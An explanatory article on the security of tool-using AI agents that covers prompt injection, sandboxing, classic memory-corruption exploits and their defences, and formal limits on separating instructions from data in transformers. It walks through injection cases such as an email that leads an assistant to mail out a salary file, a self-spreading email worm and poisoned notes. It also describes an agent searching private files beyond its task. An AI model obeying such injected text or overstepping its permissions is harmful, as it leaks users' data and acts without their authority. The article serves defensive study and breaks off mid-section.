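# Security boundaries of tool-using AI agents: prompt injection, tool misuse and sandbox escape

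## What a tool-using agent is and where its security boundaries lie

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or send a message. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. Coding assistants, browsing assistants and mail assistants all work this way. The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, defines it broadly in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

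Agents raise a security problem because they read text from strangers and also act with their users' permissions. If a stranger's text can change what the agent does, the stranger can in effect use those permissions. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction is usually called prompt injection. How far such an attack gets depends on the system's trust boundaries, the points where information or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

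### The agent loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

At the start of a session, the harness assembles a list of messages containing general instructions from the developer, descriptions of the available tools, a note on permissions and the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. A server then converts the list into a single sequence of tokens, or word pieces, called the context window. Role tags in this sequence mark whose text follows.

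The model reads the sequence and generates tokens that form either an answer to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments. A tool call is only text, and nothing happens outside the model until the harness runs the corresponding program. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model writes a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the list, and sends the whole list to the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of such calls before the model writes an answer.

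Codex begins each new model input with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. A file that the agent opened in its second step is therefore normally still in the input at its fiftieth. The harness replaces the input with a shorter version of the conversation only when it grows too long, and hostile text may or may not remain in that version.

An agent also keeps all of this material in one memory, with separators between the parts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, contrasts this with conventional programs, which have isolated interfaces for different kinds of input. The developer's and user's prompts to an agent generally count as trusted and tool results as untrusted, but the model processes them all as one continuous text.

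### One email and four boundaries

Suppose an assistant can read and send mail from a work mailbox and read files in a folder of documents. Its user asks it to summarize the morning's inbox. One of the messages, sent by an attacker, contains a request for the assistant to find the salary file and send it to an outside address.

The example is realistic. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of an email that outside security researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email looked like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring and described sending an employee's name and address to an outside system as an approved compliance step. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made a particular request that called for thorough research across the day's emails. This figure covers only one email and one request, so it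 is not an average for such attacks, but it shows that a shipped product was vulnerable to this attack.

In the running example, the first boundary the attacker's message reaches is the one between instructions and data. The user's request is an instruction, and the emails are material to work on. The harness appends every email it fetches to the context window, tagged as tool output. The tag is a signal to the model, but no software forces the model to respect it. If the model treats the attacker's sentence as a task, the text has crossed the boundary, although so far this has changed only what the model writes next.

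The model then writes a call to open the salary file, followed by a call to send it. These calls cross the boundary between the model and its tools, which is controlled by ordinary software called the harness. Before running a call, the harness can check the tool's name, the file's path and the recipient. But a request to mail a file to an outside address looks the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it, so the harness can't distinguish the two unless it also records where each piece of data came from (its provenance). Without that record, it has to rely on general rules, such as a ban on mail to new recipients, or stop to ask the user.

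Another boundary lies between the sandbox and the host. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, and the host is the machine it runs on. Suppose the file tool runs in a sandbox that exposes only the documents folder. An attempt to read passwords elsewhere on the machine would fail unless the program broke out of the sandbox, which is called a sandbox escape. But if the salary file is in the documents folder, the sandbox permits the read, so the attack can proceed even though the sandbox is working as designed.

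A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that comes with the harness. Tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software, must enforce their own limits. A mail tool added this way would therefore run outside the sandbox, even when the command-line tool runs inside it.

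The remaining boundary separates permitted from forbidden network destinations. An administrator might let the assistant reach the company's mail server and block every other address. A direct upload to the attacker's website would then fail, but the assistant could still email data to the attacker through the mail server. Tools that only fetch information can also leak data. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) points out that a search query or a request for a web address can carry data to whoever receives it.

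In the simplest version of the example, the attacker's text crosses the boundary between instructions and data, and the harness runs two calls that the user never wanted. The sandbox and network rules do not fail, because the attack never encounters them. Good containment would not have protected the salary file here, but it would have limited what else the attacker could reach. The Frontier Model Forum values containment for this reason, noting that an injection with little effect on a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions could lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

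### Sources, sinks and the threat model

Security engineers often describe an attack in terms of a source and a sink. A source is a channel through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that does harm if the attacker steers it. In the example, the inbox is the source and sending mail is the sink. OpenAI uses these terms to analyse ChatGPT. It says attackers most often try to get the assistant to take secret information from a conversation and pass it to a third party.

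An attack needs both ends, so a designer can try to block it at either one. The Frontier Model Forum relays a rule of thumb, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", that danger rises sharply when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. It gives the example of a mail agent much like the one above, and suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each remedy makes the agent less useful. For example, an assistant that skips unknown senders will also miss mail from new customers.

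Prompt injection is direct when the hostile text arrives in the user's turn, typically because the user is the attacker and wants to override the developer's rules. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working, as in the inbox attack, where the user is the victim. Wang and colleagues count 17 papers on direct injection and 20 on indirect injection among the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025.

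An attack can harm integrity or confidentiality. For an agent, integrity means that it takes only the consequential actions its owner authorised, such as payments, deletions and messages. Confidentiality means that the data it can reach stays with the people entitled to see it. An injected instruction to delete the inbox would attack integrity alone, while stealing the salary file breaches both. This overlap makes counts of papers by attack goal hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues put 30 of the 37 attack papers under integrity and only 4 under confidentiality. They add that attacks on confidentiality increasingly work by hijacking the agent's actions.

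An agent can cause harm without taking any consequential action. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, to give false summaries of search results. An inbox summary that leaves out one urgent message could do real damage, and the harness would have no suspicious tool call to stop.

To compare defences, researchers need to agree on what the attacker can do. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, set out the threat model that they regard as standard in this literature:

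- The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the design of the system, including any defence in place, and can keep revising the attack against that defence.
- The attacker does not control the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or the enforcement layer, the software that decides which actions may go ahead.
- The developer's instructions and the user's direct input count as trusted. Web pages, files, email, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents do not.

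The assumption that the user's input is trustworthy is the weakest of these, and Narisetty and colleagues qualify it themselves. People paste text from elsewhere, and Greshake and colleagues cite a trick in which a website inserts a hostile prompt into the snippet that a visitor copies. The clean separation between the attacker and the enforcement layer is also idealised, since a bug in the harness could give the attacker control of part of that layer. Assuming that the attacker fully knows the defence seems fair for products that anyone can subscribe to and probe at leisure.

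### Crossing a boundary without an attacker

An agent can also cross a security boundary while pursuing its own task, without any outsider steering it. Suppose the inbox contains a password-protected attachment, and the assistant searches the user's private files for the password so it can open the attachment and complete the summary. The user did not ask it to search those files.

In an engineering post, Anthropic separates four causes of harmful agent actions: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes (such as taking a shared resource for a test copy), prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. Only prompt injection requires an attacker, but the other causes are also a practical concern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after failures that the company's existing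 evaluations had not captured.

The cause matters a good deal for the choice of defence. An in-model defence relies on a model, through training, prompting or classification, to recognise or ignore injected instructions, and the locked attachment case involves none. External enforcement uses ordinary software outside the model to apply rules that permit or block an action, whatever led the model to request it. A rule that confines the assistant to the documents folder would stop a search of private files elsewhere, with or without an attacker. Anthropic also concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. However, it does so with a classifier, which is itself a model and which the company tuned to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

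The threat model above does not cover these cases because it describes an attacker, and they involve none. Researchers who study them have to take other measurements, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions during ordinary work, or whether it could leave its sandbox at all.

### Where the term came from

Prompt injection came to light in 2022 with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to programmers to build into their own products. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) is the security company Preamble's own account of reporting the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and making the disclosure public on 22 September.

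By then, the programmer Simon Willison had proposed the name "prompt injection" for the problem, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He published it on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was given a text to translate and followed an instruction in the text instead. Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and observed that developers were building products by joining users' text onto their own prompts. He hoped for an interface that would accept instructions and data separately, but in April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. Willison (2025) corrected the usual account of the term's origin by crediting a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it on 13 May 2022.

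These early discussions mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023 and introduced indirect prompt injection. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, open web pages, read and send mail, look up an address book and store notes. These tools used prepared content and had no connection to real systems. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to forward the hostile text to contacts in the address book, like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack to its notes and was compromised again in a new session when the user asked it to read them.

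They also tested real products. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed such prompts when they were hidden in a web page the user had open. Injections were also possible in GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, but they were very sensitive to context and much less effective inside larger programs. These qualitative demonstrations established that indirect injection was possible in working products, but they did not measure how often it would succeed.

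### Kinds of evidence

Later work fills that gap with several kinds of evidence, not all of which address the same question. The history of memory safety, the long effort to stop buffer overflows and similar attacks on conventional programs, shows which remedies worked when programs confused data with control, though a learned model differs from such programs in ways that may matter. Formal arguments can establish the limits of a type of defence if their assumptions fit real systems, and experiments on the insides of models provide evidence about why a model mistakes data for an instruction. Attack tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate means little unless the reader knows how the test was designed. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence, while an adaptive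 attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people have read good results on static benchmarks as resistance to attackers when they show only resistance to a known list of attacks. Containment benchmarks test whether an agent can get out of a sandbox when told to try. Vulnerability reports document a specific hole in a product, usually without estimating how many people it affected. Incident records cover real use but include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

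## How attacks on program memory were contained

Most computers keep a program's instructions and its data in the same memory. Both are stored as bytes, and the processor runs whichever bytes it reaches next, so an attacker who can write data into the right place may be able to change what the program does. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces buffer overflow attacks to this design and estimates that containing them took roughly three decades of layered defences.

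Flaws of this kind were once very common in widely used software. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005), in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, counted 87 memory-corruption vulnerabilities in the 126 security advisories that CERT, a US centre for reporting software flaws, published between 2000 and 2004. Engineers responded with a series of defences. Attackers and academic researchers, who generally knew how each defence worked, found ways around most of them, so the history is a long record of adaptive attacks.

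### A stack overflow, byte by byte

A running program keeps track of its active functions in an area of memory called the stack. When one function calls another, the program saves a return address there, the location of the instruction to run once the called function finishes. It often also saves a frame pointer, which marks where the calling function's variables are. The called function's own variables, including any buffer that holds input, are stored next to these two values.

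Suppose a function on a 64-bit machine reads a customer's name into a 16-byte buffer. An 8-byte saved frame pointer follows the buffer, and an 8-byte return address follows the frame pointer. The function copies the name without checking its length, so an over-long name lands as follows:

| Bytes of the input | Where they land | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | The buffer | None, since the name belongs here |
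| 17 to 24 | The saved frame pointer | The calling function may lose track of its variables |
| 25 to 32 | The return address | These bytes decide which instruction runs next |

When the function finishes, the processor takes the eight-byte return address from the stack and jumps to it. It has no record of who wrote the address, so whoever supplies bytes 25 to 32 of the name controls what the program does next.

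In the simplest attacks, the attacker also injected machine instructions and made the new return address point to them (Shacham, Page and colleagues, *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, 2004). The Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, made buffer overflows notorious. Ten years later, Cowan, Pu and colleagues observed in *StackGuard* that any single overflow was fairly easy to fix, but new ones kept appearing.

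### Stack canaries

Cowan and colleagues changed the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Their version placed an extra value, called a canary, next to each return address. It also added code that checked whether the canary had changed just before the function returned.

In the example, an 8-byte canary between the frame pointer and the return address would move the return address to bytes 33 to 40 of the input. An unchecked copy writes bytes in order, so the attacker can't reach byte 33 without first overwriting the canary with bytes 25 to 32. To pass the check, those bytes would have to match the canary's value, which the program picks at random when it starts.

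The abstract of *StackGuard* describes a technique that "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities". This claim was too strong. When the tool was first announced, Newsham (1997) pointed out in *Re: StackGuard*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, that the canary protects only the return address. If the function also keeps a flag just after the buffer to record whether the customer has logged in, an input one byte too long could change the flag without reaching the canary, and the check would still pass. Cowan (1997), in the same discussion, agreed that code without overflows would be preferable, but he expected operating-system vendors to keep shipping buggy code "for quite some time to come".

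Later compilers addressed part of Newsham's objection by rearranging a function's variables so that an overflow could reach fewer of them. However, some bugs let an attacker write to a chosen address without touching the canary, and others let an attacker read memory and learn the canary's value. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues therefore credit canaries with stopping only contiguous overwrites of the stack. That covers the textbook attack above but leaves out many other kinds of memory corruption.

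### Non-executable data and the reuse of existing code

Another approach leaves the return address exposed but prevents the attacker's instructions from running. Under a policy called W^X ("write or execute"), the system marks each page of memory as writable or executable, but never both. The stack has to be writable, so the processor will not run instructions from it. If the return address points into the attacker's input, the program crashes.

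W^X stopped attackers from running injected code, but they could still redirect a program to code already in its memory. Much of the code useful to them is in libc, the standard C library that Unix programs load, which includes a function that runs any command it receives. In a return-to-libc attack, the attacker overwrites the return address with the location of such a function and arranges the nearby bytes of the stack so that the function reads them as its arguments. W^X doesn't block this because every instruction that then runs comes from a page that is meant to be executable.

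Removing the dangerous functions from the library would not have solved this. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) presented an attack that calls no functions. It links short sequences of instructions already in the program's memory. Each sequence ends with a return instruction, which jumps to the next address on the stack, and the attacker has filled the stack with the addresses of the sequences to run. Shacham found enough of these sequences to carry out arbitrary computation.

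The attack depended on features of the x86 processor, so it might have been a quirk of that design. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the full paper that later replaced the original, ruled this out by showing that the same kind of attack worked on SPARC, a very different processor. W^X worked as specified in all of these attacks, but its designers had wrongly assumed that an attacker needs to bring new code.

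### Address randomisation and the arithmetic of guessing

An attacker who wants to reuse code has to know where it is in memory. Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes this harder by shifting the program's libraries, stack and other regions by a random amount each time the program starts. Its protection depends mainly on the number of possible positions.

Shacham and colleagues tested PaX, a security patch for Linux, on 32-bit x86 machines. PaX could not randomise the lowest 12 bits of a library's address, because libraries must start at a page boundary. It also kept the top 4 bits fixed so that programs could still reserve large blocks of memory. The remaining 16 bits allowed 65,536 possible positions.

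If the layout stays fixed, an attacker can try each of the 65,536 positions without repeating a guess. Each position is equally likely to be right, so the average number of guesses is (65,536 + 1) / 2, or about 32,768. The layout stayed fixed in Apache, the web server in the test, because its child processes share one layout. When a wrong guess crashes a child, the server starts another with the same layout.

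Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810. The current version of Apache had no known overflows, so the researchers added one modelled on a real overflow in an Oracle add-on. They attacked over a fast local network, with up to 150 server processes running at once. An attack across the internet would probably have taken longer, although the number of guesses would have been the same.

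Re-randomising the memory layout adds at most one bit of security, however often the system does it. If the system chooses a new layout after every wrong guess, the attacker can no longer rule out positions. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/65,536, so the attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average, about twice as many as against a fixed layout. In general, for n random bits, the attacker needs about 2^(n-1) guesses against a fixed layout and 2^n against one that keeps changing.

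Adding random bits helps much more. Shacham and colleagues thought that a 32-bit system could randomise at most 20 bits without major changes, which would make the attack take 16 times as long, or just under an hour at the speed of their test. They expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits to randomise. Guessing 40 bits at the same speed would take about 115 years on average, and they reasonably ruled it out as a threat.

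They also considered a program that watches for crashes and reacts to them, but found no good setting for it. If it shuts the server down after a single crash, anyone who can cause a crash can take the website offline. If it reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and will succeed in about two and a half days on average.

Having many possible memory positions does not help if the program leaks the right one. PaX shifts a whole library by a single offset, so an attacker who learns the address of one function can calculate the addresses of all the others in that library. Carlini and colleagues call such leaks the main limit of ASLR.

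### Control-flow integrity

Unlike canaries and randomisation, which rely on a secret value, control-flow integrity (CFI) relies on a fixed list of permitted jumps that does not need to be secret. In *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005), software maps every permitted jump in a control-flow graph before the program runs, and the program must then follow that graph. The paper assumes that an attacker can change anything in the program's data memory at any time.

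Their example is a small program in which a function called `sort2` sorts two lists. It calls a general function, `sort`, once for each list, and tells it which comparison to use: `lt` (less than) for one list and `gt` (greater than) for the other. The calls in the graph look like this:

```
sort2 --- direct call ---> sort --- indirect call ---> lt   (label 17)
                            |
                            +------ indirect call ---> gt   (label 17)
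```

The call from `sort2` to `sort` is direct, which means that its destination is written into the code. It needs no check, because the attacker can't modify the code. The call from `sort` to the comparison function is indirect, because its destination depends on a pointer in memory, which an attacker could change. The CFI tool therefore puts a label, here the number 17, at the start of both `lt` and `gt`, and adds a check before the call:

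```
copy the pointer from memory into a register
if the code at that address does not start with label 17, stop the program
otherwise, call the function at that address
```

Copying the pointer into a register prevents an attacker who controls memory from changing it between the check and the call. Returns get similar checks. The two places in `sort2` where `sort` may return both carry the label 55, and `sort` checks for that label before it returns.

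CFI's guarantee depends on three assumptions: the labels appear nowhere else in the code, the program can't modify its own code, and it can't run data as code. If it could run data as code, an attacker could write instructions into a buffer, put the expected label in front of them and pass the check. CFI therefore builds on W^X's separation of writable and executable memory. Abadi and colleagues proved their method correct under these assumptions for a simplified machine.

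The researchers also built a Windows version of control-flow integrity (CFI) that worked on existing programs without their source code. On a standard set of computation-heavy programs, it increased running time by 16% on average and 45% at worst. The researchers then reviewed a number of well-known exploits and recently reported vulnerabilities by hand and judged that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them.

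The exceptions were the Nimda worm and similar exploits, which took advantage of servers that misread input such as web addresses to make them launch a command shell or another dangerous program. The servers followed a permitted path to the launch, so a CFI check would not have detected the attack. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that CFI does not prevent attacks that stay within the control-flow graph. At the time, it was unclear how much an attacker could do within the graph.

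### Attacks that stay within the permitted graph

In the sorting program, an attacker could change the pointer from `lt` to `gt` while `sort` is working on the list that should use `lt`. Both functions carry label 17, so the check passes and the list comes out in the wrong order. Carlini and colleagues call this control-flow bending. Every jump is in the graph, but the run as a whole may be one that could never happen in normal use.

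The attacker could also leave the pointer alone and change the numbers in the list. The program would then behave exactly as if those numbers were its real input. Carlini and colleagues call an attack data-only if its sequence of instructions matches some possible legitimate run. No check on the sequence of jumps can detect such an attack, however precise the graph is.

Chen and colleagues showed that the same method can take over real servers, including WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server. When a user logs in, the server drops its administrator privileges and adopts the user's identity. For certain operations, it briefly regains those privileges, then restores the user's identity from a number it keeps in memory. The attack ran none of the attacker's code on the server and caused no unusual jump. It used a memory bug to change the stored number to 0, the administrator's number. The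 next time the server ran its normal routine for giving up privileges, it kept them, and the attacker could read and replace any file on the machine.

Chen and colleagues carried out comparable attacks on SSH, Telnet and web servers. They corrupted user identities, configuration settings, input the program had already checked, and variables recording whether a login had succeeded. Each attack did as much damage as a conventional exploit of the same bug. The researchers chose open-source programs with well-documented flaws, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of software is vulnerable in this way. The attacks also required studying each program's source code closely by hand. Chen and colleagues suspected that this effort was why attackers rarely used them, and expected that to change once defences made hijacking harder.

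Carlini and colleagues then asked what attacks would still be possible against even a perfect version of CFI. They assumed a graph that contains a jump only if some legitimate run of the program uses it. Nobody knows how to compute such a graph, so the test favours the defence. They examined six real programs and checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurred in normal use. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six.

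CFI was particularly weak at protecting returns. In the sorting program, `sort` may return to either of two places in `sort2`, since both carry label 55. An attacker could make the second call return to the point just after the first, so that `sort2` repeats work it has already done. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a protected copy of the return addresses, so that each function can return only to its actual caller. Adding one stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs. It helped because it tracks calls as the program runs, which a fixed graph cannot do. Plain CFI was enough to make an old flaw in Apache unexploitable, because the flaw was useful only for redirecting a function pointer.

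Developers of CFI tools often reported the percentage of possible jump destinations that their tool removed, but the same paper warns that this figure does not measure whether an attack would succeed. Carlini and colleagues applied a looser, more practical kind of CFI to a tiny vulnerable program and its libraries. The number of destinations fell from about 1.85 million to about 19,600, a 99% reduction. But an attacker needed only five suitable fragments of code to take full control, and all five were among the destinations that remained.

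The survey *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) concludes that data-only attacks can do as much damage as hijacking a program's control flow and that defenses against them are still inadequate.

### Memory-safe languages

Canaries, W^X, randomisation and CFI try to limit what an attacker gains from an overflow, whereas memory-safe languages such as Java, Go and Rust prevent the overflow itself. Pant and colleagues place these languages at the end of the sequence of defences because they eliminate this class of bug.

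In a memory-safe language, the 16-byte buffer in the earlier example would have a known length, so writing byte 17 of the name would cause an error and leave the saved frame pointer and return address intact. The login flag in Newsham's objection would also be safe. Data-only attacks like those Chen and colleagues demonstrated also start with memory corruption, so memory safety would prevent them too. None of the other defences achieves this, which is a strong reason to see memory safety as the real solution to overflows.

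Abadi and colleagues note that the guarantees of memory-safe languages such as Java and C# apply to the source code. The software that runs the language may fail to enforce them, and so may components written in an unsafe language that the program calls. Existing C programs also gain no protection until someone rewrites them in a memory-safe language, so defences for old code remained useful despite their known gaps.

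Memory safety also does not prevent a program from misinterpreting its input. The Nimda worm exploited that kind of error, and a program in any language can pass untrusted text to another system that treats part of it as a command.

### SQL injection and parameterised queries

Databases had this problem with SQL, the language programs use to send them commands. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and builds each command by inserting whatever the visitor typed between quotation marks in a fixed piece of SQL. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark, the name ends early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The visitor can then read or delete other people's records. As with the stack overflow, data ends up where the system expects control information.

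Parameterised queries protect a website's database without having to judge whether input is harmful. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the customer's name. The database works out the structure of the command before it puts the name into the slot, so a quotation mark in the name is treated as an ordinary character. A filter, by contrast, has to anticipate every harmful form of input, and it may also reject customers whose names contain an apostrophe. Narisetty and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that structural defences succeeded where detection failed.

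SQL injection fits this lesson very well. A parameterised query doesn't need a secret, a list of known attacks or an estimate of the visitor's intentions, and it takes the programmer little effort. The history of memory attacks fits less well, because canaries were useful even though they are a form of detection. Unlike an input filter, a canary check requires no judgement, because it compares a value with its known original.

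However, a parameterised query protects only the structure of the command. If a visitor types another customer's name, the database will look up that customer, so the website needs a separate access check to decide whether the visitor should see the record. Similarly, a program with perfect CFI still depends on the values in its memory being correct.

### What the successful defences depended on

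W^X works because the hardware can enforce a marker on each page of memory. The processor checks the marker whenever it fetches an instruction, and an attacker can't change it just by labelling input as code. Programs can change it through the operating system, though, so the defence also depends on the rules about who may do so. In their test of the looser kind of CFI, Carlini and colleagues got around W^X by using an ordinary system function to make pages of existing code writable and then overwriting them.

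CFI needs a graph that is known before the program runs. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that this is difficult for programs that generate or modify code as they run, or that load components nobody anticipated, but they argued that most software is fairly static. Even Apache, which administrators can extend with modules, has a configuration file that limits, before the program starts, which modules it can load. CFI also needs the graph to be narrow enough that the permitted jumps are mostly harmless, and the attacks on perfect CFI showed that in large programs they often aren't.

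Parameterised queries depend on SQL's grammar, which has exact rules about which parts of a command are instructions and which are values. The programmer marks a slot for a value, such as a name, and the database's parser applies the rules before it processes the visitor's text. Whatever the visitor enters in that slot is therefore treated as a value. Narisetty and colleagues point out that natural language has no grammar of this kind.

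## Formal limits on separating instructions from data inside a language model

Almost all language models are transformers, a neural-network design that puts instructions and data through the same computation throughout. In June 2026, Pant and colleagues published what they present as a proof that no defence working entirely inside such a model can be perfect, but their argument supports a narrower conclusion.

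### Why a transformer has no type for instructions

A transformer first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, taken from a single table. The word "send" therefore gets the same embedding whether it comes from the user's request or from a stranger's email. The model also encodes each token's position, but this shows where the token is in the context window, not who wrote it.

The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, a step known as attention updates every token's numbers (its hidden state) with information from the tokens before it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the basic formula for how strongly token i draws on token j:

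```
score(i, j) = (h_i · h_j) / √d
```

Here h_i and h_j are the two hidden states, and d is the length of each list. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Real models first multiply each state by learned weights, but those weights are also the same for every source. The formula has no term for where either token came from.

The model therefore has to infer a token's source from context. According to *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), current training leaves models to rely on position, formatting conventions and statistical patterns. Role tags help, but they are also tokens, and Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can copy such markers into an email. A harness can prevent this forgery by labelling each block of text with a random code that changes with every request, as in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov,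 2026). But the label is still an instruction that the model may not follow, whereas the processor enforces W^X markers.

### What separation means and how to measure it

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found no established definition of separation, so they proposed one. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then add a probe x, a short unrelated request, to one input or the other and compare the results. The separation score is the average of

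```
D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

where g gives the probability of every possible output and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can directly compute how well a model separates instructions from data, because the model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore built a test from probes whose answers contain a word unlikely to appear otherwise. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

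The practical score covers only the probes that a model answers when they are part of the instruction. It is the share of those probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are part of the data. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instruction and 60 of those 80 in the data. It leaves 20 unanswered, so its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers in the instruction, is 80%.

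Nine models from 2023 and 2024 had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% on a test of 9,160 items. The test put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's turn, which is somewhat harsh because developers train models to do what users ask. A prompt that explained the difference between instructions and data raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, but GPT-4 had helped write the test, and it still answered hundreds of probes despite explicit instructions not to. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5% but reduced their average utility from 67.8% to 50%.

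Larger models did not separate instructions from data better than smaller ones. Zverev and colleagues suggest that smaller models may score well because they struggle to do two tasks at once. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), which tests models on harmless distractors such as to-do notes and formatting hints, also reports that larger models are less robust.

These results are all averages over harmless text. An attacker can keep trying requests and needs only one to work, so a security guarantee has to cover the worst case.

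### The inseparability argument

Pant and colleagues begin with what they call a prompted action model. It reads a trusted text s followed by an untrusted text u, converts both to vectors with the same embedding table, and assigns a probability to each possible action. An action can be an ordinary word or a control decision, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory.

They then define a security property, Semantic-Faithful Control. If two untrusted texts mean the same thing for the task at hand, the model must give its control decisions the same probabilities in both cases:

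```
if u and u' have the same meaning, then control(s, u) = control(s, u')
```

In the inbox example, the attacker could ask for the salary file in plain English, in an encoded form, or in English followed by a string of meaningless characters. Semantic-Faithful Control requires the assistant to be equally likely to open the file in all three cases.

The argument that no transformer can guarantee this starts with provenance. Pant and colleagues ask how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. The answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of representation. TV is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. When both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest achievable error is

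```
P = ½ (1 − TV)
```

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.98, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − 0.98), or 1%. Out of 10,000 items, half of them trusted, the best possible classifier would misjudge 100 on average. The error rate reaches zero only if TV is 1.

For raw embeddings, the total variation distance (TV) between instructions and data must be below 1 because the two share words. Pant and colleagues compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on the tokenizer. Weighted by token frequency, the two collections overlapped by 52% to 55%. Anyone guessing the source from a single token would therefore be wrong at least 26% to 27% of the time.

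The argument then turns to how untrusted text reaches the states that determine actions. When the model is about to write its next token, attention computes a weighted sum over the context window:

```
new state = sum over trusted tokens   (weight × value)
          + sum over untrusted tokens (weight × value)
```

As a much simplified example, suppose each value is a single number, and the user's request has a weight of 0.8 and the email a weight of 0.2. If both values are 1, the new state is 1. If the attacker rewrites the email so that its value becomes −4, the new state is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the email has changed the state from which the model picks its next action. Giving the email no weight would prevent this, but then the assistant couldn't summarize it.

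The last part of the argument concerns training, which covers only some of the endlessly many forms a request can take without changing its meaning. A model that behaves well on those forms may still behave badly on others, unless its architecture forces it to treat them all alike. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, and so none can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

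### Testing the proof

Much of the conclusion about provenance depends on an assumption. After a few transformer layers, the hidden state for "send" can reflect the text around it, including the role tag. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that trusted and untrusted representations still overlap in these later states. This assumption puts the total variation distance (TV) below 1, which immediately implies a nonzero error. They argue that a model without any overlap could not process user input in the same space as instructions. This seems too strong, because a hidden state could carry a reliable mark of its source and otherwise be ordinary.

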